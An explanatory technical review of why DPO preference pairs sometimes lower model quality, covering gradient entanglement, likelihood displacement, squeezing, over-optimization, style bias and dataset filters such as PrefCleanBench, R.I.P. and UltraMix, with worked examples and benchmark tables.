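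The strength of the starting model is another possible explanation. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the two datasets with rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B raised the average slightly, and the three with rejected answers from Gemma 2 9B or OLMo2-1B-Instruct lowered it. OLMo2-1B-Instruct is the finished assistant that the Allen Institute built from this starting model, and it solves 67% of GSM8K problems, compared with 52% for the starting model. Training against its answers may have steered the starting model away from answers better than its own. Training Tülu 3 to prefer Qwen 2.5 72B's answers over Qwen 2.5 32B's could have harmed it in the same way. But this doesn't explain the losses of Qwen1.5 7B and Mistral, which came from the dataset with rejected answers from the weak Qwen3-0.6B.

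Training both OLMo 2 models on four datasets with the same prompts could settle most of this. The answers would come from either one pair of models or a pool, and would be labelled by either the models' general strength or a judge. All four datasets would need the same average answer quality and the same difference in quality within preference pairs, and each run would need its own learning-rate search, enough training steps and several seeds. If the pool did better under both kinds of labelling, variety would be the cause. If the judge's labels made the difference, a single pair of models would be good enough with better labelling.

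To test the role of style, a third model could rewrite both answers in every pair, using the same format throughout, without changing the reasoning or correcting mistakes. Curci and colleagues consider it impractical to control style in such a mixed dataset, because the relevant features differ by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. It should be feasible for mathematics alone, since a program can check that the final answers haven't changed. If single-pair data then worked as well as the pool, the models' stylistic habits would explain the original difference.

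## What theory says about how a pair can do harm

Answer quality and label accuracy don't fully explain why some preference pairs improve a model and others make it worse. Another approach is to derive how a DPO step changes a model's probabilities. These analyses show that training can make the chosen answer less likely, and they identify pairs for which this tends to happen. They are much less useful for predicting whether a benchmark score will fall.

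### The gradient of the DPO loss

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each of the model's parameters, and every training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. A pair with margin $m$ has the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$, whose slope with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' gains, and the reference model's probabilities in it are constants. A step on one pair therefore moves the parameters in proportion to

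$$\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{(a-b)}_{\text{direction}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. The weight sets the size of the step and gives the most influence to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The direction combines a push that raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a push that lowers the rejected answer's.

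Both pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere. Apart from a common factor, a small step in the direction $a-b$ changes the two log-probabilities by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) = |a|^2 - a\cdot b, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) = a\cdot b - |b|^2$$

The chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's is $|a-b|^2$, so the chosen answer's lead grows unless the two gradients are equal. But the chosen answer becomes less probable whenever $a\cdot b$ is greater than $|a|^2$. If the gradients are perpendicular, $a\cdot b$ is zero and the chosen answer becomes more probable. If they point the same way and $a$ has length 1 and $b$ has length 2, the change is $1-2=-1$ for the chosen answer and $2-4=-2$ for the rejected one. Researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes it as one way a model can rank pairs better while its probabilities get worse.

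### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −50 to −55 and the rejected answer's from −52 to −70. The margin is then $0.1 \times (-5+18) = 1.3$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.241, which suggests successful training. But the chosen answer is now $e^5$, or about 150, times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In the extreme case, the probabilities of both answers fall towards zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) aims to prevent this.

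The loss depends only on the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and the easier way to widen that lead is to lower the rejected answer's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. The chosen answer's log-probability can rise by at most 0.92, where its probability reaches 1, but the rejected answer's can fall without limit. Driving the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore minimizes the loss whatever happens to the chosen answer.

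The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three answers. The chosen one starts at 0.3, the rejected one at 0.4, and a third, which is in no pair, at 0.3. Training might move these to 0.525, 0.175 and 0.30, or to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The chosen answer is three times as likely as the rejected one in both cases, so the DPO loss is the same, but the second model gives the unseen answer four times out of five.

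Contradictory labels leave even more room for this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset with two contradictory pairs, one ranking answer A above answer B and the other ranking B above A. A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives nearly all of it to an answer outside the data.

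The probability of a specific answer of several hundred tokens is typically so small that lowering it further has little direct effect. A log-probability of −50, for example, corresponds to about $2\times10^{-22}$. Any harm comes from changes to the next-token probabilities, because these affect every answer that contains similar text.

### Pairs whose answers are too similar

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) linked displacement to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Two solutions to a mathematics problem might be identical except for one digit. The text before that digit has the same probability in both solutions, so it cancels out of the margin. After the digit, the same words follow in almost the same context, and DPO pushes their probability up in the preferred solution and down in the rejected one. The model processes such similar contexts in almost the same way,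 so a small imbalance between the pushes can make the words less likely in both solutions.

Their remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer falls below its starting probability. As Cho and colleagues write it, the new margin is

$$m' = m - \lambda\beta\max\big(0,\,-g(y_w)\big)$$

where $g(y_w)$ is the chosen answer's gain. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), the strength $\lambda$ ranged from 5 to 500 in *Smaug*. With $\lambda=5$, the margin of 1.3 in the worked example becomes $1.3-2.5=-1.2$, and the loss rises to 1.46 instead of falling to 0.241. The rejected answer would have to lose more than six times as much log-probability as the chosen one for the loss to improve. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty only discourages a fall. Driving the rejected answer to zero still minimizes the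 loss, and in their toy experiment DPO-Positive could still shift probability to answers outside the data.

Displacement doesn't require long or nearly identical texts. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train three models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

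Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with the token's own output vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, and the output vectors are $(-2, 1)$ for "No", $(-3, 0)$ for "Never" and $(2, 1)$ for "Yes", where the first number represents meaning. The hidden vector then moves in the direction $(1, 1)$, which changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" has risen because subtracting one negative word's vector from the other's cancels most of the negative meaning.

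To prove results for longer answers, Razin and colleagues assumed that training can adjust every hidden vector freely, whereas in a real network the vectors all depend on shared parameters. They also assumed infinitely small training steps and began with a single pair. From this they derived a risk score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, then

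$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - |H_w|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall, $a\cdot b > |a|^2$, but uses hidden vectors instead of gradients. A higher score means a greater risk that the probability will fall.

They tested the score on UltraFeedback by training each model on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in sets with higher CHES scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The measure suggested in *Smaug*, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. However, the CHES score partly measures length. Nearly all products of hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score.

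Razin and colleagues' most worrying experiment used on-policy data. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers per unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than other answers. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and for those a reward model picked the better one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, although the data was meant only to teach refusal. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

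Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. The comparison did not include a random 5%, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data. But DPO did not lower the refusal rate on a set of pairs that other models wrote and people labelled, which suggests that the similarity of the answers within each pair was the main problem.

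### Rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write

A second explanation for displacement is training on rejected answers that are very unlikely under the model. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, express the effect of one training step on any other answer's log-probability as a product of three terms. The first depends on the model's current probabilities, the second on how similarly the model processes the two texts, and the third on the gradient of the loss. To add up these effects over many steps, they assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training.

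Pushing down a rejected token has a side effect called squeezing. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and the last is the rejected one. Pushing it down also raises every other token's score, by an amount proportional to that token's current probability. A step of size 1 lowers the rejected token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0016 and raises the top token's from 0.90 to 0.958. The two middle tokens fall to 0.023 and 0.018, less than half their former probabilities, although the data did not mark either as rejected.

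Where both answers have had the same text so far, the push on the chosen token exactly cancels this side effect on the other tokens. Once the answers diverge, it may not. Squeezing is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model gives its top choice a very high probability. Off-policy answers contain more tokens that are unlikely under the model, so Ren and Sutherland expect them to cause more squeezing, especially in long training runs.

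They tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability went, they added up the log-probability of the most likely token at each position along the chosen answers. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. The model had shifted probability toward its top-ranked tokens, whether or not they were good choices, which may explain why DPO sometimes produces repetitive text.

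If unlikely rejected answers are the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then applied DPO as usual. With ChatGPT as the judge, their model beat the ordinary one in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. This supports the explanation, but the comparisons didn't test mathematics or knowledge.

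*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends this account to models that read images as well as text. It attributes the harm to "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small but which training still pushes down disproportionately hard. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where pushing answers down makes the model's errors grow fastest. It proposes a training method that avoids sharply curved regions. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push on a rejected answer according to the pair's current probabilities.

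### Too much training

Even useful pairs can do harm if training goes on too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this for methods with a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second, less accurate reward model on its labels. Optimizing too hard for the second model's score can lower the gold score, an effect known as over-optimization.

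DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 experiments. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones from the dataset. To measure how far each model had moved, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average gain $g(y)$ over answers that the trained model writes. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a weak penalty for drifting did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest.

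With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used also fitted these win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula describes the results but doesn't explain them, and a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well. Since $a$ and $b$ come from finished runs, a developer can't use the formula to decide in advance when to stop. The training loss doesn't help either, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

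These experiments also complicate the idea that a less likely chosen answer is a sign of harm. Suppose SFT has already taught the starting model to write answers like the chosen ones. The average gain of such answers is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(y)\big] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

KL divergence is never negative, so almost any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. In the Reddit experiments, the win rate rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some displacement is necessary for improvement.

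### Style that crowds out facts

A pair can also do harm by teaching the wrong difference. Pan and colleagues derived the ideal solution that DPO moves towards. If an answer appears with probability $\pi_w$ among the chosen answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ among the rejected ones, then

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

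With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power. Answers twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected become 1,024 times as likely, relative to answers equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this solution, but the formula helps explain why a small, consistent difference, such as three headings against two, had an exaggerated effect in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

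Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied a case in which differences in style outweighed differences in facts. They first taught Llama 3 8B the content of 265 stories through further next-token training on synthetic texts. To correct the model's mistakes, they then ran DPO with a reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. But about two thirds of the model's answers were already factually correct, so most pairs differed only in length, wording and format. DPO lowered the probability of these correct answers along with the wrong ones.

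Take five pairs, two with a factual difference and three with only a difference in style. If each difference contributes one unit, training moves the model two units towards the facts and five towards the reference answers' style. Dropping the three style-only pairs still leaves two units of style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reverse their labels and multiply their weight by

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

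where $p$ is the share of pairs with a factual difference. Here $w$ is $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, and the style units cancel, since $2 - 3\times\tfrac23 = 0$. The proof assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair and simply adds to the factual one, and it holds only at the start of training.

The starting model scored 56.21% on multiple-choice questions about the stories, which it had to answer from memory. DPO at the learning rate from the original DPO paper peaked at 52.77% and ended at 47.01%. Lower learning rates only brought DPO back to about the starting score. Reversing the labels gave 59.17% in the best run, and the best results from three random seeds averaged 58.55%. In a second test, on facts that change over time, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%. Two other models showed the same contrast.

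Part of the effect was due to length. A variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from both answers reached 57.32% on the stories. Ordinary DPO also made the model's answers shorter, whereas after training with reversed labels the model recalled the relevant facts before choosing an answer. Some of the difference may come from how much the model wrote before answering. Scores on six general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, barely changed during preference training with any of the methods, so those tests would not have revealed the loss. Half of the training data was general preference pairs, which may have kept the scores stable.

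### From probabilities to benchmark scores

The two accounts of displacement imply that nearly opposite kinds of pairs are risky. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the riskiest pairs have very similar answers, while in Ren and Sutherland's, the risk comes from rejected answers that are far from anything the model would write. A developer who avoids one kind could end up with more of the other. The source of the answers doesn't reliably predict harm either. Razin and colleagues saw harm from on-policy refusal data, while Geng and colleagues improved Tülu 3 by more than six points with answers from other models. The prediction about long training has held up better. Three passes over UltraFeedback harmed the early Tülu 3 model at settings where one pass helped.

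These analyses track the probabilities of answers in or close to the preference data, so none of them predicts a benchmark score. A fall in those probabilities may not matter if the chosen answer loses probability to a good rewording of it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links displacement to losses in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct, so the lost probability is more likely to go to a wrong answer.

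Displacement may also affect only a small part of an answer. Im and colleagues found that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in an answer had typically fallen by about 10. A few such tokens can make a whole answer look far less likely while the rest of the model's writing improves.

If displacement causes benchmark losses, preventing displacement should prevent the losses. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO and with several methods meant to limit displacement. One of these methods adds an SFT term that raises the chosen answer's probability. Their own method, N-DPO, adjusts for length and penalizes any change in the combined probability of the two answers. The table shows the change in the average score on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge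 and WinoGrande, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral 7B, benchmarks | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | OLMo 7B, benchmarks | OLMo 7B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 |
| DPO | −2.80 | 23.66 | −3.25 | 21.72 | −1.58 | 8.96 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.81 | 18.22 | +1.38 | 15.92 | +1.28 | 4.42 |
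| DPO with SFT term | +3.88 | 20.11 | +0.53 | 4.12 | −4.89 | 2.69 |
| N-DPO | −0.98 | 25.48 | +3.04 | 24.97 | +0.72 | 9.88 |

DPO lowered the benchmark average of all three models, and DPO-Positive did not. But DPO-Positive also removed the whole gain on AlpacaEval, so it may have avoided the drop mainly because the models learned less. N-DPO is better evidence that displacement matters, because it beat DPO on both measures for every model.

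Other results are less favourable. OLMo lost three times as many benchmark points with the SFT term as with DPO, even though the term raises the probability of the chosen answers. Cho and colleagues point out that at common settings this term outweighs DPO's own push on the chosen answer by at least ten to one, so the training is mostly imitation. When Im and colleagues added their penalty to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, OLMo's loss on benchmarks grew from 0.73 to 4.81 points.

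The results also vary widely between the benchmarks behind the averages. The same DPO run that lowered Llama's WinoGrande score by 9.55 points raised its MMLU score by 4.71. The starting MMLU score was 43.28, far below the 65.03 that the raw Llama 3.1 8B model scored in *Fixing It in Post*, so part of the rise may reflect the form of the answers more than knowledge. Displacement alone does not explain why one score rose and the other fell.

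## Filters that judge each pair on its own merits

The mathematics of DPO explains how a pair can do harm, but it doesn't predict which pairs in a public dataset will lower a benchmark score. A more direct approach is to remove the pairs that look bad and retrain the model. If those pairs caused a drop in the score, the drop should disappear, so filtering can test an explanation as well as repair a dataset. The simplest filters use only the contents of each pair, regardless of which model will train on it.

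A filtered dataset is also smaller, and training on less data sometimes helps by itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore recommends comparing answers selected by a reward model with randomly selected answers. If models trained on the two sets are equally good, the reward model's scores added nothing useful.

### How the filters work

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compare 13 filters in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The 13 are variations on five procedures.

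The most obvious method is to have an LLM judge each pair again. GPT-4o receives the prompt and both answers in random order and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The filter flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. Checking 160,000 pairs this way costs about $350.

A reward-gap filter can clean a dataset without an outside judge. Yeh and Li train eight reward models on the dataset, each with a different random seed, and average the reward gap, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They then flag the 10 to 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps, including those where the rejected answer scores higher. Because the reward models learn from the dataset's own labels, the filter finds labels that contradict the general pattern. It can't find a mistake that runs through the whole dataset, because the reward models learn that too.

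A voting filter scores both answers in a pair with six public reward models. A model votes against the label if it scores the rejected answer higher. The filter flags the pair when at least four models vote against the label, or all six in a stricter version.

Two filters use tags based only on the prompt, not on the answers or the label. A small language model tags each prompt with its topics and intentions, such as "travel" or "ask for a summary". One filter keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, using the number of tags as a measure of complexity. The other selects for variety by skipping prompts whose tags are already covered.

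The last procedure uses perplexity (how improbable a model finds a text) to estimate how much a prompt helps the model predict the answer. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of an answer is

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

If an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −2.0 without the prompt and −1.2 with it, the answer's IFD is $e^{1.2}/e^{2.0} = 0.45$. A value above 1 means that the prompt made the answer harder to predict, so the answer may not fit the prompt. A very low value suggests that the model can already answer such a prompt. The filter removes pairs whose chosen answer has an IFD above 1, then removes a fixed share of the remaining pairs, starting with the lowest values. A variant subtracts the rejected answer's IFD from the chosen answer's and flags the pairs with the smallest differences.

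### Removing a pair or flipping its label

A developer can either remove a flagged pair or flip its label, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one. Let $q$ be the share of flagged pairs whose labels are really wrong. As with randomly flipped labels, wrong labels cancel out correct ones at the start of DPO, so the average push towards better answers from the flagged pairs is proportional to

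$$\underbrace{1-2q}_{\text{keep}}, \qquad \underbrace{0}_{\text{remove}}, \qquad \underbrace{2q-1}_{\text{flip}}$$

In this calculation, it is best to keep the flagged pairs as they are if fewer than half of their labels are wrong, and to flip the labels if more than half are. Removing the pairs never beats both of these options, so if removal works better in practice, the reason must be something other than reversed labels. For example, both answers in a pair may be bad, in which case neither label is worth training on.

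The value of $q$ depends on the judges. Suppose 85% of the labels are right, a single judge is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge then flags as many correct labels as wrong ones, so $q$ is 50% and the filter gains nothing. If six such judges make independent errors and at least four must vote against a label, $q$ rises to about 97%. If all six make the same errors, $q$ falls back to 50%, so adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

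### Thirteen filters on four datasets

Yeh and Li tested the filters on HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Only UltraFeedback's labels came entirely from a language model. For each version of each dataset, they trained the raw Llama 3 8B model with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. They scored the finished model's answers with a reward model not used in the filtering, and the table shows the average scores.

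| Filter | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
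| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Most tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Most varied tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

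Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the best score on all four datasets. Most of the other filters were unreliable. Eight of the 13 lowered the score on HelpSteer2, and ten lowered it on UltraFeedback, where even majority voting raised it by only 0.144. When Yeh and Li rescored the models with a different reward model, QRM, no model trained on filtered UltraFeedback data beat the one trained on the uncleaned data. The benefit is therefore least certain for UltraFeedback, the only one of the four datasets with fully synthetic labels.

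Removing flagged pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had voted against and 50 that it had not voted against. Many of the flagged prompts were poor, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or made up, so neither deserved to be chosen. Some flagged labels were also right, and flipping made them wrong.

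Flipping had another disadvantage in this experiment. SFT trained on the chosen answers, so flipping a label made the model imitate an answer that the dataset had marked as worse.

But flipping doesn't fully explain the very low score of 3.179 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing only the pairs with a unanimous vote against them flips nothing, yet it gave 3.273. Removing every pair with a majority vote against it takes out those same pairs and more, and it raised the score by a third. It is hard to see why removing fewer pairs should halve the score. The paper gives one score per setting, so some of the extreme results may come from training runs that went badly.

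Yeh and Li suggest that a committee does better than one judge because its mixed votes remove more pairs of harmful answers, but the independence of its members' errors is a better explanation. A single judge has to pick one answer, so it keeps about half of these pairs. If six reward models vote at random, at least four vote against the label only 22 times in 64, or 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge.

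The tag filters checked no labels and kept only 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, yet the score on that dataset rose by about 0.7. A random 6,000 prompts might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report that test.

It is also unclear how much data to remove. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20 to 30%, but with the reward-gap filter, the UltraFeedback score fell steadily from 3.992 to 3.731 as the share removed grew from 10% to 40%. On HelpSteer2, the score rose from 5.657 to 6.534 when the share removed grew from 10% to 20%. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that how a filter chooses pairs makes almost no difference on two tests of instruction following when it discards 20% or 40% of them. Performance fell sharply when the 90% of pairs with the smallest reward differences were discarded.

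The majority vote also worked fairly well in other settings. With seven other training methods, it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. One exception was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell sharply from 6.920 to 4.305. With four other starting models, the majority vote raised the reward every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered it in five of the eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

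Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each model with the one trained on uncleaned data, and counted ties as wins. Two equally good models that tied in a fifth of their comparisons would each score 60% on this measure, so a score above 50% does not necessarily mean an improvement. In the CPO case where the reward fell so far, the model trained on filtered data won or tied 70.5% of the time.

Both measures are judgments of quality. Yeh and Li didn't test mathematics, coding or knowledge, and they give no scores from before DPO. Their results rank the filters but don't show whether any of them prevents a loss of ability.

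### Prompts with widely varying answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, propose a filter based on the idea that unclear prompts lead to poor answers that vary widely. They took about 190,000 prompts that people had typed to a chatbot and had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 64 answers to each. They scored the answers with a reward model and used the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They kept a prompt only if the rejected answer was long enough, scored high enough, and didn't score too far below the chosen one. They set the three cut-offs by trying different values.

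After DPO on the remaining prompts, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 57.8%, 9.4 points higher than with all the prompts. The starting model scored 20.9%, so the filter added to an already large gain rather than preventing a loss. The filtered data also beat unfiltered data at every training-set size, so training on less data can't explain its advantage. Six other filters, including tags and IFD, brought only marginal gains. LLM judges scored all three main tests, so any gains in mathematics or knowledge remain unknown.

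The length rule may have helped by making length a weaker clue to the label, which has little to do with prompts. Dropping pairs with a short rejected answer leaves fewer pairs in which the chosen answer is obviously longer.

The R.I.P. filter removes the pairs with the largest reward gaps, whereas the reward-gap filter in PrefCleanBench removes those with the smallest. These results don't conflict, because the pairs with the smallest gaps differ between the two datasets. In the R.I.P. data, from Yu and colleagues, a reward model had picked the preferred and rejected answers, so no gap was negative and the pairs with the smallest gaps had similar answers. In PrefCleanBench, the pairs with the smallest gaps include some where the reward models score the rejected answer above the preferred one.

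### The UltraMix recipe

Djuhera and colleagues tested filters on benchmarks instead of judged quality. They built UltraMix from the five datasets they had compared, using these steps:

1. They kept a pair only if a large Llama model had rated its prompt good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and a reward model had scored the chosen answer above the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, they dropped the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs they dropped the lowest 80%, to keep code from taking over the mixture.
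3. Where several pairs had the same prompt, they kept the one whose chosen answer had the highest reward. This left about 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.
4. They added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model.
5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards, even though the prompts were only of average quality.

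The table shows the scores of the Llama 3.1 8B model after each stage.

| Test | Starting model | TuluDPO | 170,000 pairs | 187,000 pairs | 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 50.09 | 53.96 | 54.16 | 55.36 | 56.04 |
| IFEval | 72.45 | 80.35 | 79.38 | 80.19 | 81.13 |
| MATH | 12.08 | 22.66 | 21.22 | 22.03 | 23.56 |
| HumanEval | 57.93 | 67.24 | 65.61 | 68.06 | 69.05 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.84 | 56.78 | 61.45 | 63.85 | 63.32 |
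| WinoGrande | 76.40 | 75.30 | 74.98 | 76.38 | 77.06 |

Compared with TuluDPO, the first filter barely raised the model's average score and lowered its scores on instruction following, mathematics and coding. One reason may be that filtering for quality also changes the mix of tasks. Information-seeking prompts fell from 38% of TuluDPO to 31% of the first mixture, and reasoning prompts from 9% to 6%. Mathematics took up a slightly larger share, but the number of mathematics pairs fell from about 46,000 to 32,000. A loss of pairs can't explain the lower coding score, because the number of coding pairs rose slightly.

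All eight models averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher after DPO on the final mixture than after DPO on TuluDPO. None scored lower than before DPO on any of the 14 benchmarks. Training on TuluDPO had lowered six of the 112 scores (eight models on 14 benchmarks), all on WinoGrande or MuSR. This is the best evidence so far that filtering can prevent losses as well as increase gains.

Djuhera and colleagues decided which pairs to restore after seeing the first mixture's scores, then tested the new mixtures on the same benchmarks. The recipe may therefore work better on those benchmarks than on others. Adding the last 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the data, raised 13 of the Llama model's 14 scores. A second run with a different random seed, or with 3,000 random pairs, would show how much of that rise came from the choice of pairs.

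They also tried the filters separately. These are the Llama model's average scores with each version of the mixture:

| Training data | Average of 14 |
|---|---|
| Reward-model filter only | 51.74 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 |
| Quality and task filters, no reward-model filter | 52.86 |
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 |
| Full UltraMix | 56.04 |

None of the partial recipes matched unfiltered TuluDPO. With the reward-model filter alone, the GSM8K score fell below the starting model's, from 76.19 to 74.97. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues trained on each of the five datasets separately, removing pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model's scores had improved the results every time. The same kind of filter wasn't enough to make a good mixture of all five, probably because it doesn't balance the tasks.

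Djuhera and colleagues report that their recipe also beats "RIP-style" filtering. But their version of the filter keeps the pairs with the largest reward gaps, while R.I.P., the filter from Yu and colleagues, keeps pairs with small gaps, so the comparison doesn't test R.I.P. The comparison table also seems to contain errors. One column exactly repeats the scores of the 170,000-pair mixture, and the Qwen model's scores after the supposed filtering are within 0.03 of its TuluDPO scores on every benchmark.

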